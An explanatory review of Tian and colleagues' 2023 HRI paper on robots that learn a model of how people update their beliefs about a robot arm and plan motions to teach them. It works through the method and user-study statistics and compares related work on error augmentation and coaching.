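# Ran Tian and colleagues on modeling and influencing how people learn from robots

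## What problem does the paper address?

Human-robot interaction studies how people and robots work together, and one of its standard cases is a person steering a robot arm they have never used before. Suppose this person underestimates the arm's inertia and expects it to move as soon as they gesture forward. When the arm lags, they gesture more forcefully, and the arm overshoots the cup they wanted to reach. Their first commands are poor because they misunderstand how the arm moves. As they watch what each gesture does, their understanding improves, and so do their commands.

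*Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (2023) starts from this case and adds that what the person learns depends on what they see the arm do, which the robot's control software partly determines. So the robot's actions affect the person's learning whether or not any designer meant them to. Ran Tian, Masayoshi Tomizuka, Anca Dragan and Andrea Bajcsy, who wrote the paper, were all at the University of California, Berkeley at the time. They presented it at the HRI conference in Stockholm in March 2023 (pages 350 to 358 of the proceedings).

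Their central claim is that robots should "understand and use this influence". This means a robot should have a model that predicts how a person's ideas will change, and should use those predictions to choose its motions. Tian and colleagues give two purposes for this.

The paper models how people learn from robots for two purposes. The first is to help people better. A robot that assists with a task has to estimate what the person is trying to do and what they believe about the robot. If these change during the session, an early estimate becomes outdated and the robot gives the wrong help. The second purpose is teaching. The robot chooses motions that quickly correct the person's understanding, so that they can soon do the task alone.

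The two purposes can conflict. If a robot corrects for its own lag without telling the operator, it moves smoothly, but the operator keeps the wrong belief about inertia. To teach the operator, the robot may have to move worse for a while so that the lag becomes obvious, which is roughly what the robot did in the paper's user study.

Like the arm, any robot whose movements a person can see influences what that person learns, even if the robot is badly tuned. This alone doesn't show that robots should use that influence. Using it requires a decent prediction of how people learn, which Tian and colleagues name as the key challenge. Nobody knows the exact rule by which people learn, so Tian and colleagues propose treating learning as a dynamical system, meaning a state and a rule that gives the next state, and estimating the rule from data.

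### The concepts the paper uses

The state of that system is the person's *internal model*, which is what they currently believe or want that guides their actions. The paper writes it as θ_H, a short list of numbers. For the novice operator, θ_H might hold an estimate of how strongly the arm responds to a command, the place they want the arm to reach, or the way they would like it to get there. Tian and colleagues also give everyday examples, such as not knowing what lemon juice does to cream, or finding out that you like something only after you try it. The paper uses the same notation for all of these, though a preference can't be checked against a measurement in the way an estimate of inertia can.

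The *human learning dynamics*, written f_L, are the rule for how θ_H changes with what the person observes. In the opening example, the operator observes the gap between the motion they asked for and the motion they saw, and f_L maps that gap and the old estimate of inertia to a new estimate.

*Teleoperation* means controlling a robot from a distance, here by hand gestures. In plain teleoperation the robot executes whatever the person commands. In *shared autonomy* it executes a blend of the person's command and its own. The paper uses a weighted average, in line with earlier work on shared control that includes a 2013 formalism by Dragan and Siddhartha Srinivasa:

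u = α·u_R + (1 − α)·u_H

Here u_H is the person's command, u_R is the robot's planned guidance, and u is the command that the motors carry out. The weight α ranges from 0, where the person has full control, to 1, where the robot does. Tian and colleagues set α = 0.5 both in the simulations and with real people, so the person and the robot have equal weight.

If an operator asks for 10 centimeters per second and the robot's guidance is 2, the arm moves at 6, a blend of the two. An operator who doesn't know about the blending will think the arm is sluggish and revise their idea of it accordingly. The robot influences what people learn by changing what they see. Tian and colleagues model the person as similarly unaware, reacting to the arm's position without allowing for any contribution from the robot. They say this fits people who are doing the task on their own or who don't know how the robot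 is guiding them.

Subtracting u_H from both sides of the formula gives u − u_H = α(u_R − u_H), so at α = 0.5 the executed command differs from the person's by half the gap between the robot's command and the person's. This limits the robot only if u_R is itself limited. Otherwise, the robot could produce any executed command u by choosing u_R = 2u − u_H. The paper instead restrains the robot through a penalty in its objective that grows with the departure from what the person asked for.

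Tian and colleagues link what people believe to what they do by treating a person as *noisily optimal*, which means the person is more likely to take better actions but does not always take the best one. The probability of a command is proportional to exp(Q_H(x, u_H; θ_H)), where x is the current state of the world (the arm's position, for instance) and Q_H is the total reward the person can expect from giving the command u_H now and acting well afterwards. The person is about 2.7 times as likely to choose one command over another if its Q_H is 1 unit higher, and about 20 times as likely if it is 3 units higher.

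Q_H depends on θ_H, so "better" means better given what the person currently believes and wants. An operator who stops the arm too late may be choosing sensibly for an arm without inertia. Their mistakes therefore carry information about their beliefs, which a robot can infer from the recorded commands. This works only if the assumption is roughly right. A tired or distracted operator also stops too late, and it is hard to tell the two explanations apart from commands alone.

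A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, is the standard mathematical model of decisions over time. It has a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action, and a reward for each step. Solving it means finding a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that collects the most reward in the long run. In an ordinary robotics problem, the state describes physical things such as the position of the arm. Tian and colleagues add θ_H to the state, so that planning also accounts for the effects of the robot's actions on the person's mind.

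### What earlier work left out

Roboticists had modeled people for years before 2023, and some had modeled people who learn. Tian and colleagues contrast their contribution with several lines of this work.

Inverse reinforcement learning estimates a reward from a person's actions, whereas ordinary control computes good actions from a known reward. Researchers have used it to recover driving preferences, the gaits people want from an exoskeleton, and the goals behind a reaching movement. In 2018, Sid Reddy, Dragan and Sergey Levine extended the idea to beliefs. If someone's commands make no sense under the true physics but would make sense under some other physics, the person probably has that other physics in mind. According to Tian and colleagues, a key assumption in all this work is that the person's internal model stays fixed. That may do no harm with an experienced user, but a novice's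 beliefs change between the early commands and the late ones. A method that fits a single belief to the whole recording will tend to settle on one in between, which the novice may have held only briefly.

Other roboticists modeled the person as learning, but chose the learning rule in advance. The most common choice is Bayesian updating, in which the person starts with a probability for each possibility and each new observation shifts weight toward the possibilities that made it most likely. Several groups used this for goals and preferences. One group modeled a person's trust in a robot as a linear system with Gaussian noise. Another modeled changing preferences with a bandit algorithm, which tries several options to learn which is best.

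People do not reliably follow any of these rules. Tian and colleagues cite research in which people seem to make small corrections in the direction that reduces their error, fail to take in everything they see when there is too much, or persistently over- or underestimate. Cognitive science doesn't settle which rule to use, either. Tian and colleagues read a 2010 review by Thomas Griffiths and others as finding that both exact Bayesian inference and a cruder gradient-based estimate are compatible with probabilistic theories of the mind. A slightly wrong rule may be good enough for a robot that only predicts the next command. A robot that plans to change someone's beliefs depends on the rule much more, because it chooses its motions for the effect that the rule predicts.

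Tian and colleagues learn the rule f_L from recordings of people getting used to a robot. In 2020, Reddy, Levine and Dragan had fitted a similar model of how people estimate the state of the world, such as where things are. Tian and colleagues present their work as a generalization of that model to preferences, goals and beliefs about physics. They accept that a rule learned this way is specific to the task it was learned from.

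A third line of work deals with influence directly by treating the robot and the person as players in a game, each choosing actions based on what the other will do. An autonomous car that plans this way can predict that a driver will brake if it edges into the lane, and can edge in for that reason. Tian had worked on such models himself, in a 2022 paper on safety with Liting Sun and his three later co-authors. These planners capture people's reactions, but a driver who brakes today may brake the same way tomorrow without having learned anything about the car. This is Tian and colleagues' main objection to game-based planning, and it is a serious one for teaching, because teaching has to change the person in a way that lasts after the robot stops acting.

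The most similar methods use a neural network to learn a *latent strategy*, a compressed code for how the person is currently behaving. The network also learns how the code changes from one round of interaction to the next, and the robot uses this to steer the person toward behavior that suits the robot. Annie Xie and colleagues published a method of this kind in 2020, and Sagar Parekh and colleagues published another in 2022. These methods do account for the person changing over time, but the person's internal model is somewhere in the code, and no particular number represents "believed inertia". They also model changes only between rounds, whereas a novice with a robot arm learns within seconds.

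An explicit θ_H lets a designer write the goal of teaching as a formula for reducing the distance between θ_H and the true value. Tian and colleagues also say that teaching a person the correct internal model would not be possible with latent representations. That seems too strong, because one could reward a robot for how well the person later does without help, without specifying which belief had to change. The explicit version clearly does offer a target that people can read and check.

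Tian and colleagues study only how robots influence people through physical action. They leave aside the effects a robot can have through its gaze, its appearance, what it displays or the order in which it sets exercises.

### Ran Tian and his later work

Ran Tian, who also goes by Thomas, earned his doctorate at Berkeley under Tomizuka and Bajcsy. As a student, he worked for a long period at Waymo, the driverless-car company, on large models for driving. He is now a research scientist in NVIDIA's Autonomous Systems and Physical AI Research group, according to his staff page, *Thomas Tian*. In December 2026, he was first author of a post in which NVIDIA (2026) introduced a 2-billion-parameter model that controls humanoids and other robots from camera images and written instructions.

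By 2025, Tian was speaking publicly about a different kind of mismatch between people and robots. The abstract of his April 2025 talk in the Maryland Robotics Center's *Future Leaders in Robotics and AI Seminar* concerns robotics foundation models, which are large networks trained on large amounts of data that can be used for many tasks. Tian argues that robots built on these models do not automatically get better at doing what people prefer, and often get worse at it, because the training objective is only a stand-in for what users care about. His slides for a talk titled *Towards Safe and Aligned Embodied AI* give the example of a robot, trained by copying demonstrations, that picks up a bag of chips when told to but crushes the chips.

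To fix this, Tian asks people to rank videos of the robot's behavior, then adjusts its vision system until it represents behaviors they like equally as similar. He uses the result as a reward for further training. For tasks such as handling the bag of chips, 20 rankings from people were enough to generate another 200 synthetic ones, and the retrained robot held the bag by its edges. Tian reports alignment scores about twice those of the other methods on average, for the same amount of human effort.

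The 2023 paper and the 2025 talk both use the word "align", but for different changes. In the paper, the robot acts to bring the person's internal model closer to the robot's model, which stays fixed. The talk is about training the robot to fit the person's preferences.

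## How does the robot learn how a person learns, and plan to change it?

Before a robot can plan to change what a person believes, it needs the learning rule f_L in a form it can compute. Tian and colleagues write the rule as

θ_H(t+1) = f_L(θ_H(0), x(0), …, x(t+1), u_H(0), …, u_H(t))

The person's next internal model depends on the one they started with, every state they have seen (including the one their latest command led to), and every command they have given. The robot's commands u_R aren't inputs, because the modeled person is unaware of them. These commands affect the person's internal model only through the states they help produce.

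### Estimating beliefs from commands

Nobody can record θ_H, so the training data contain only states and commands. Tian and colleagues replace f_L with a neural network and search for the weights φ that make the recorded commands most probable.

The search starts from a guess at φ and at θ_H(0). Running the network over a recording gives a value of θ_H for every time step. For each step, one can then calculate how likely a noisily optimal person with that θ_H would be to give the command that the real person gave. The sum of the logarithms of these probabilities scores the guess, and training adjusts the guess to raise the score:

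maximize over φ and θ_H(0): Σ log P(u_H(t) | x(t); θ_H(t))

The sum runs over all recordings and time steps, and θ_H must follow the network's rule throughout. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood estimation.

In general, this problem is too hard to solve directly. The probability of a command depends on Q_H, the total reward the person expects, and finding Q_H means solving a control problem. Because θ_H changes over time, each time step has its own control problem, and each adjustment to φ changes all of them. Training also needs gradients, which requires knowing how the solution to each control problem changes when θ_H changes slightly.

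### The linear-quadratic approximation

Both difficulties go away if the person thinks of the motion as linear and has a quadratic reward:

x' = Ax + B·u_H and r_H = −xᵀQx − u_Hᵀ R u_H

Here x' is the next state, A describes how the state evolves on its own, and B describes how it responds to commands. Q penalizes distance from the target and R penalizes effort. The learning rule f_L can still be as nonlinear as the network allows, because the approximation covers only how the person plans.

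Control engineers have long known the solution. The lowest possible total cost from state x is xᵀPx, where the matrix P solves the discrete-time algebraic Riccati equation:

P = AᵀPA − AᵀPB(R + BᵀPB)⁻¹BᵀPA + Q

The best command is −Kx, with the gain K = (R + BᵀPB)⁻¹BᵀPA. Q_H is a downward-curving quadratic in the command, so its exponential is a bell curve, and a noisily optimal person's commands follow a Gaussian distribution with mean −Kx and covariance ½(R + BᵀPB)⁻¹. This formula replaces an integral over every command the person might have given.

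In a simple example that is not from the paper, an arm moves along a line according to x' = x + b·u, and the operator chooses commands u to minimize the sum of x² + u² over all steps. The true b is 0.5, but the operator believes it is 1. The Riccati equation reduces to b²P² − b²P − 1 = 0, so P is 1.618 under the operator's belief and 2.562 under the true physics. The corresponding gains are 0.618 and 0.781, so the operator, who expects a more responsive arm, gives gentler commands than would be optimal.

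From x = 1, the operator commands −0.618 on average and expects the arm to land at 0.382, but it lands at 0.691. The operator can learn from that difference, and the robot can learn a little about the operator's belief from each command. The average commands under the two beliefs differ by only 0.163, while this operator's commands vary with a standard deviation of 0.44, so the robot needs dozens of such commands to tell the beliefs apart with any confidence.

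Training the network still requires the derivative of P. East, Gallieri and colleagues had derived it in closed form in *Infinite-Horizon Differentiable Model Predictive Control* (2020) to train controllers to imitate an expert. Differentiating both sides of the Riccati equation gives an equation that is linear in the unknown change in P, as *Automatic differentiation of Sylvester, Lyapunov, and algebraic Riccati equations* (2020) also shows, so it is easy to solve. In the example, the derivative of P at b = 1 is −0.894, so raising the believed b to 1.01 lowers P by about 0.009. Tian and colleagues multiply this kind of derivative by the network's own derivative, which standard software provides, and train the network by gradient ascent.

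The network is a transformer, which can use every earlier item in a sequence when it computes an output. A smaller network first encodes each state, command and next state together, and the transformer computes the next θ_H from the series of encodings. Tian and colleagues chose a transformer because it doesn't assume a particular theory of how people learn. It could represent someone who corrects a little after every error, or someone who ignores errors until they are large. However, it needs a lot of data, and it may fail on people who learn differently from those in the recordings.

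### What θ_H stands for

The same equations cover physics, goals and preferences, with θ_H in a different place each time.

| What the person is learning | What θ_H contains | Where it enters | Network output in the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the robot moves | A and B, or parts of them | The motion the person expects | 2 numbers for a simulated lander, 4 for an arm |
| Which goal to reach | The goal position | The cost, with x − θ_H in place of x | 2 probabilities for three trays |
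| How to reach it | Q and R | The weights in the cost | 3 numbers, the diagonal of Q |

For the trays, the network outputs the person's degree of belief in two of the goals, and the third probability is whatever remains.

For each use, the designer also has to decide what to hold fixed. When the person is learning physics, Tian and colleagues assume that the robot knows the person's objective. When the objective can change, they assume that the person understands the physics. They need some assumption of this kind because a mistaken belief and a different objective can produce the same behavior. In the example, a second operator could know that b is 0.5 but mind effort 1.81 times as much as the first. Both operators would have a gain of 0.618 and the same spread in their commands, so their commands would have exactly the same distribution from every position. The robot could tell them apart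 only over time, since the mistaken operator will push harder after learning that b is 0.5.

*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) faced the same ambiguity when estimating beliefs that stay fixed. With recordings of only one task, its method could explain a person's commands by assuming the person expects every action to lead straight to the target. The paper recommended recording several tasks and favoring internal models close to the real physics. A model in which beliefs can also change from step to step can fit the same commands in even more ways.

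### Planning with the learned model

With the learned rule, the robot can plan in the Markov decision process whose state is the pair (x, θ_H). In each simulated step, the robot chooses u_R, and the model draws a command u_H from the person's Gaussian distribution. The model blends the two commands into u, then computes the next x from the physics and the next θ_H with the transformer.

For teaching, the robot's reward at each step is

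r_R = −|θ_H − θ*|² − |u − u_H|²

where θ* is the true value, such as the arm's actual responsiveness. The first term penalizes the person's error and the second penalizes changes to their command. Once the person's belief is correct and stays correct unaided, the robot does best by leaving their commands alone. With a reward for completing a task the robot's way, the same planner can also change what the person wants, which raises questions of its own.

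Tian and colleagues train the robot's policy with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO alternates between collecting experience with the current policy and using that experience to improve it. In each round, it removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set limit, typically 20 percent. Schulman and colleagues tested PPO on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. PPO scored 0.82 with that limit and −0.39 without any.

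The policy trains on experience generated by the learned model, because no volunteer could sit through that many practice sessions, and after a few they would no longer be a novice. But this means the policy can only be as good as the model. For the simulations, Tian and colleagues varied the robot's commands at random while collecting data, so the model was trained on many kinds of intervention. For the user study, they trained it only on people working unassisted, so the robot had to plan interventions using a model trained without any data on how people respond to them.

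The planner also simplifies in two ways that the paper doesn't discuss. It treats θ_H as known, although the robot has only the transformer's estimate. And f_L depends on the whole history, but the planner's state holds only the current x and θ_H. Two people with the same current belief may react differently to the same motion if one has just seen the arm behave strangely, and the planner can't represent that difference.

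*AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method to teach drone racing, with PPO, blended commands and a noisily optimal learner, but specifies the learning rule by hand. A simulated learner's skill rises or falls with set probabilities after each success or failure, and the probabilities vary between training runs so that the coach can cope with different people. The coach is rewarded for the learner's gain in skill, and during real lessons it keeps a probability for each possible skill level. A hand-specified rule needs much less data about learning than a transformer does, but the coach can't detect from a single skill score that a pilot has misjudged the drone's inertia.

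### Teaching by exaggeration

In the one-dimensional example, suppose the robot contributes u_R = 0 with α = 0.5, so the arm carries out half of each command. The operator commands −0.618 and sees the arm move by only 0.155, as if b were 0.25, so the arm seems even less responsive than it is.

Suppose also that the operator's belief moves 30 percent of the way to the apparent value at each step. With the exaggeration, the belief goes from 1 to 0.775, 0.618 and 0.507, so it is almost correct after three steps. Without it, the belief goes from 1 to 0.85, 0.745 and 0.672. A fourth exaggerated step would take the belief past the true value to 0.430, so the robot must stop exaggerating before then. If the robot instead doubled every command to compensate for the weak response, the arm would land exactly where the operator expected, and the belief would stay at 1.

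When the robot should stop exaggerating depends on the learner. Someone who moves 50 percent of the way at each step would be at 0.344 after the same three exaggerated steps, which is further from the truth than the 0.563 they would reach in three steps without the lesson. Tian and colleagues used one average model for everyone in their user study, and they name personalized models as future work. Kamboj, Ranganathan and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Curriculum Design for High-dimensional Human Motor Learning*, estimate each person's skill during practice to choose what the person practices next. In tests that included 36 people with a hand exoskeleton, their method sped up learning by about 23 percent compared with a random order of exercises.

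The teaching reward also limits how much the robot should exaggerate. Ignoring noise, the penalties for an unaided operator who starts at x = 1 add up to 0.49 over all steps, all of it for mistaken belief. Halving three commands reduces that part to 0.34 but adds 0.25 for interference, raising the total to 0.59. Reducing only the first command, by about a quarter, lowers the total to 0.47. Because the reward has no weights on its two terms, measuring commands in centimeters per second instead of meters per second would change how much the robot exaggerates.

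The arm in the user study also exaggerated its defect at first. *Assisted Perception* (Reddy, Levine and Dragan, 2020) had earlier used a similar idea, with software that altered what people saw instead of how the machine moved. In a lunar landing game, the software learned to exaggerate the tilt indicator, and people landed better, possibly because they tend to underestimate tilt.

### What the assumptions cost

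The linear-quadratic form assumes a quadratic cost, which can't describe a person steering around an obstacle, and linear motion, which poorly describes a car in a tight turn. In *Proximal State Nudging*, Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) call this form a strong assumption and don't model the learner explicitly. Their planner estimates how much better a person would do from each state with help than without it, and steers practice toward the states where the difference is largest. It needs an expert controller and recordings of novices with and without help. Because it has no θ_H, a designer can't specify which false belief to correct.

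Exaggeration works only if the person doesn't account for the robot's contribution. An operator who knew that the robot was halving their commands would double the apparent 0.25 and get 0.5, as they would have alone. Srivastava and colleagues argue that people can connect results with their own actions only when assistance is low, so their system gives less help where there is most to learn. Tian and colleagues keep α fixed, but their robot can still leave a command unchanged by setting u_R equal to u_H.

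People may also come to expect the robot's behavior. In an example from *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2025), a driver slows down the first few times an autonomous car cuts in, but later speeds up to block it. An f_L that was fitted once and then frozen can't follow such a change if the recordings contained nothing similar. The paper counts the 2023 method among those that work in the short term, and it defines influence more narrowly, as a change in a person's behavior that also raises the robot's reward. In its own method, the robot keeps several possible models of the person and updates them during the interaction.

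I think the riskiest assumption is that people's actions are noisily optimal. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that if a person has another bias, such as short-sightedness, the transformer will learn values of θ_H that compensate for it, and the robot may then influence the person in unintended ways.

The one-dimensional example shows how this could happen. An operator who knows that b is 0.5, but looks only one step ahead, commands −0.4 from x = 1. A far-sighted operator would give that command on average only if they believed b was 2.1. From average commands, the robot would infer that the first operator thinks the arm is about four times as responsive as it is. It would then dampen their commands to correct this supposed error, which would push their correct estimate of b below 0.5.

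Researchers disagree about how much damage a wrong model of behavior does, at least in the related problem of inferring fixed rewards. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that an arbitrarily small error in the model can cause a very large error in the inferred reward. Their proof relies on a person who departs from the model on exactly the recorded actions, which is unlikely in practice. They also proved that the expected error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the model's error if the log-probability of each action curves downward strongly enough as the reward parameters vary. Their experiments, including one with simulated people who were still learning the task, fit this more hopeful result. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*,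 are more pessimistic and conclude that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the reward.

For a goal on a line, the Gaussian model meets the curvature condition because the log-probability of a command is a downward parabola in the goal's position. The real person's behavior would also have to meet this condition. Neither paper covers the case where a learning rule is fitted together with the beliefs it produces. In that case, an error in θ_H at one step can carry over into every later step.

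## Did people learn faster when the robot taught them?

### Simulated learners

Nobody can check the network's estimates against a real person's θ_H, so Tian and colleagues began with simulated learners, whose beliefs and learning rules they had written.

The learners practiced on two machines. In Lunar Lander, they fire a spacecraft's engines to keep it upright as it descends, and have to find out how strongly its rotation responds to the engines. The other is an arm with seven joints, which they steer through a series of goals. One motor is defective and takes 0.15 off the speed they command toward a goal in the x direction. The arm's true responsiveness is 0.4, so a command of 0.5 moves it 0.14 in one step, while a working motor would move it 0.20. The learners have to discover both the responsiveness and the reduction in speed.

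Tian and colleagues simulated two kinds of learner on each machine. Gradient learners adjust their belief a little after every step. Threshold learners do the same, but skip the adjustment when the gradient is too small. The researchers collected 50 demonstrations for each environment, starting from random positions. As the network trained on these recordings, it gave the recorded commands a higher probability and predicted θ_H more accurately. This happened for both learners on both machines. So commands alone can reveal a changing belief, at least in learners with the quadratic reward the method assumes.

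The next test compared four conditions. In active teaching, the robot planned with the learning rule it had inferred, and in the "oracle" condition it planned with the true rule. In passive learning the robot did nothing, and in the fourth condition it disturbed the learner's commands at random. Active teaching corrected the learners' beliefs about as well as the oracle did, and faster than passive learning or random disturbance. Tian and colleagues plot these results but don't state how much faster active teaching was.

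The robot usually stopped altering the learner's commands once the learner's belief was nearly right, but with the arm and the threshold learner it never stopped. When this learner's remaining error is small, the gradient falls below the threshold and learning ends. The error still lowers the robot's reward at every step, so the robot keeps altering commands. A real operator who learned this way would never get to use the arm unaided.

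The comparison with passive learning is weaker than it looks. As the paper prints the rule, gradient learners change their belief in the direction that makes the executed command u more probable:

θ_H(t+1) = θ_H(t) + η·∇P(u(t) | x(t); θ_H(t))

η sets the size of the adjustment, and P is the probability that a noisily optimal person with the belief θ_H would give that command. The formula doesn't include the resulting motion, so these learners never compare what they expected the arm to do with what it did. They treat the executed command as if it came from someone who knew the machine, and move their own belief toward that person's.

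Without a robot, the executed command is the learner's own, so it reflects the learner's current belief and carries no information about the true physics. If the formula used the logarithm of P, the adjustments would average out to zero. Because it uses P itself, the belief drifts toward values under which commands vary less. In the earlier one-dimensional example, where the true b is 0.5 and the operator believes it is 1, this drift would on average push the belief above 1, further from the truth. It would also push the belief above 1 if the true b were 2.

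Random disturbance adds noise to the commands, but it doesn't add information about the machine either. Only the two teaching robots chose commands using the true physics, so the printed rule favors teaching by construction. The released code may use a different rule, and if that rule compares expected with observed motion, this objection no longer applies. The comparison between active teaching and the oracle is valid in either case, because both taught the same learners. Their similar results suggest that a rule inferred from 50 demonstrations can be almost as useful for planning as the true one.

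Under the printed rule, the robot would also teach by demonstration rather than by the exaggeration described earlier. From x = 1, the operator commands −0.618 on average, whereas someone who knew the true b would command −0.781. With α = 0.5, the robot can turn the first command into the second by contributing −0.944. Success with these learners is therefore little evidence about whether exaggerating a defect helps people.

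### Ten people and a biased arm

In their user study, Tian and colleagues used a real seven-joint arm, a Kinova Jaco, and a webcam. Participants pointed with an index finger to direct the end of the arm parallel to the table. They had to reach four goals in counterclockwise order, tracing a diamond. Everyone first practiced with the ordinary arm. Software then gave the arm a bias in either the x or the y direction, so one arm could serve as two unfamiliar robots.

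Twelve people got used to the biased arm without help, which provided the data for the learning model. Ten others took part in the test. All 22 were aged 18 to 34, came from the campus community and had technical backgrounds. Eighteen were men.

Learning to use one biased arm prepares a person for the next, which makes it hard to compare two conditions in the same person. Each of the ten participants therefore experienced both active teaching and passive learning, but with a different bias each time. For example, the robot might teach someone about the x bias, and that person would then learn the y bias alone. Tian and colleagues counterbalanced the order as evenly as possible with ten people and four arrangements, and had everyone use the ordinary arm again between conditions to reset their expectations. Each condition had three trials of about a minute.

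The main measure was action optimality distance, the squared difference between a person's command and the best command under the robot's true physics. It used the person's command before the robot blended in its contribution, so the robot couldn't improve the score just by steering well.

People's commands were closer to optimal with active teaching. An analysis of variance, which compares the difference between conditions with the scatter in the data, gave F(1,19) = 12.943. The paper reports p = 0.001, but this F value corresponds to about 0.002. With either p-value, a difference this large would be very unlikely if teaching had no effect.

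Each person contributed to both conditions, but the analysis uses the direction of the bias as its random effect instead of the participant. Comparing each of the ten people with themselves would leave 9 degrees of freedom instead of 19. The same F would then give a p of about 0.006, but F could also be higher or lower.

Tian and colleagues predicted that people would become good operators *faster*, but the evidence for this is less clear. They split each session into halves. If teaching speeds up learning, the gap between the conditions should change from the first half to the second, but the test for such a change was only marginally significant (p = 0.098). The evidence is stronger that people gave better commands on average over the whole session.

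In the recorded paths, people who learned alone kept weaving around the diamond. With active teaching, the arm at first strayed further from the path because the robot was exaggerating the bias. Later, it followed the path more closely than it did for unaided people at a comparable time. In one run that Tian and colleagues plot in detail, the participant's commands and the executed commands point in different directions early on and line up later. The early detour is a drawback of the teaching that action optimality distance leaves out, because it measures people's commands rather than the arm's path. The detour hardly matters on a table with four targets, but it would matter near a hot stove.

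In a questionnaire, participants reported no significant gain from teaching in their performance (p = 0.689) or their understanding of the robot (p = 0.299). Tian and colleagues suggest that people used each robot too briefly to notice a benefit. They give the time as one minute, though three one-minute trials would make it three. It was also hard for participants to judge the effect of teaching, because nobody tried the same bias both with and without a teacher. With ten people, a paired comparison has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about one standard deviation and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one, so the questionnaire could easily have missed a moderate gain.

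### How much the study can support

The ten participants were young and had technical backgrounds, so the results may not hold for operators in general. The robot also relied on an average model of how people learn, so it could respond to each person's commands but not to how that person learned.

Another doubt is that the training data came from people learning without assistance, none of whom had seen the bias exaggerated. The model may still have predicted the effect of exaggeration well. But any robot that exaggerated the bias for a while and then stopped might have taught people equally well, with no model of learning at all. The study can't distinguish these explanations because it compared active teaching only with no help. The simulations included a random condition, but the user study had neither that nor a simple exaggeration written by hand.

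Another possible alternative to the robot's teaching method is to start with easy practice. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effects of errorless motor learning* (Wong, Yuen and colleagues, 2026) examines training that constrains the environment so that beginners make few mistakes. A robot arm could do this by hiding most of its bias at first and revealing it gradually.

The most important omission is a test with the robot's teaching switched off. Researchers who study movement distinguish what people can do during training from what they have learned. In *Haptic training*, Basalp, Wolf and Marchal-Crespo (2021) reviewed 40 studies in which healthy people trained with robots that pushed or guided them. They call what people do while the device is active "performance", because its feedback can mask their real ability, and define "learning" as the improvement from a test before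 training to a test afterwards without the added feedback. They recommend waiting at least 24 hours before the second test so that temporary effects can fade.

By these definitions, Tian and colleagues measured performance. Their robot tends to intervene less as the person improves, so the last commands in a session may come close to an unaided test. But people could also have given better commands because they were reacting to what the robot was doing at that moment, or to the different positions it had brought the arm to. Asking them to do a few diamonds unaided at the end of the session, and a few more the next day, would have helped to show whether the improvement was learning.

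### Does exaggerating errors help people in the long run?

The closest established technique is *error augmentation*, in which a device makes a learner's mistakes look or feel larger than they are. Tian and colleagues' robot instead exaggerates a defect of the machine to change a person's belief, but both methods rely on people learning more from errors they can easily notice.

Experiments on error augmentation show why performance during practice is a poor guide to learning. In *It Pays to Go Off-Track*, a 2016 study, people practiced tracing a curve. One group used a device that amplified their errors. They made more errors during practice than either a control group or a group that the device kept close to the line, but then did best on the tests of learning. In the user study with the arm, people gave better commands during training, but that advantage could disappear afterwards.

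The benefit sometimes outlasts the training device. *Visual error augmentation enhances learning in three dimensions* (2011) had people reach for targets with their movements reversed, and those who trained with augmented errors still did better after the augmentation ended. In their review, Basalp and colleagues found more mixed results. Methods that make practice harder, including error augmentation, helped people learn spatial accuracy but not timing, which is fairly encouraging for a task like tracing a diamond. In letter-writing and line-tracing studies, however, people who trained with error augmentation had improved when tested later, but not significantly more than people who trained without it. Harder practice could also lower motivation.

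Very short training may have little lasting effect. Participants in *Haptic Error Modulation Outperforms Visual Error Amplification* (2019) practiced an altered way of walking for four two-minute intervals. By the long-term test, they had generally not become significantly better at tracking the desired ankle movement. Participants in the arm study also had little time, about three minutes per condition.

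Studies also disagree about who benefits. In one stepping experiment that Basalp and colleagues describe, initially skilled people gained from harder practice, while weaker ones gained more from ordinary practice. If the same holds for an unfamiliar robot arm, harder practice may not suit novices. But *Haptic Guidance and Haptic Error Amplification* (2024), which studied training for robot-assisted surgery, found that trainees who started with worse combined scores for error and time benefited more from both guidance and amplified errors. This result may be more relevant to the arm, since surgical robots are also teleoperated.

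The amount of exaggeration also matters. According to *Error Fields* (2023), error augmentation mildly helps on a variety of tasks, but too much impairs learning.

In *Influence of error-augmentation on the dynamics of visuomotor skill acquisition*, Parmar and Patton (2024) used a stricter measure of learning. They reanalyzed an experiment in which 15 people reached for targets while a computer distorted the relation between their arm and a cursor. On about a quarter of the trials, the cursor vanished during the reach, so people couldn't correct themselves on the way and their errors reflected what they had learned.

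Like Tian and colleagues, Parmar and Patton treat learning as a dynamical system, but the state they model is the person's error rather than a belief. They compared 11 possible rules, and the one that best predicted the errors of new people used the last two errors instead of only the latest. If beliefs work similarly, a planner that tracks only the current θ_H lacks information that would help it predict the next one.

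Each task ended with 30 trials in which the learned adjustment could fade. After ordinary training, it faded with a time constant of 4.3 trials, meaning that about a third of it remained after 4.3 trials. The time constant was 2.9 trials for people who had trained with doubled errors and 21.1 for those who had trained with tripled errors. Parmar and Patton take this as confirmation that some settings lead to longer retention, but neither difference from ordinary training was statistically significant (p = 0.51 and p = 0.08). Using a simpler model, they also found that errors shrank faster during training when the computer doubled them, though that setting showed no sign of better retention.

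### Z-COACH, a teacher that researchers did switch off

In *Shared Autonomy for Proximal Teaching*, Srivastava, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2025) tested their students without help. Their system, Z-COACH, teaches beginners to race a simulated car around a two-mile California track with a steering wheel and pedals. It chooses which skill to coach based on how assistance changes each student's driving, without modeling what students believe about the car. The idea comes from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who used the term "zone of proximal development" for the gap between what learners can do alone and what they can do with help.

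A student first drives two laps alone, then two laps with an automatic driver that has 80 percent of the weight in the blended command (α = 0.8), then one more alone. Z-COACH divides the track into segments and estimates which skills each one requires, using laps by an expert and comments that a coach made to another student. It then calculates, for each skill,

zpd(skill) = Σ (relevance of the skill to the segment) × (score with help − score alone)

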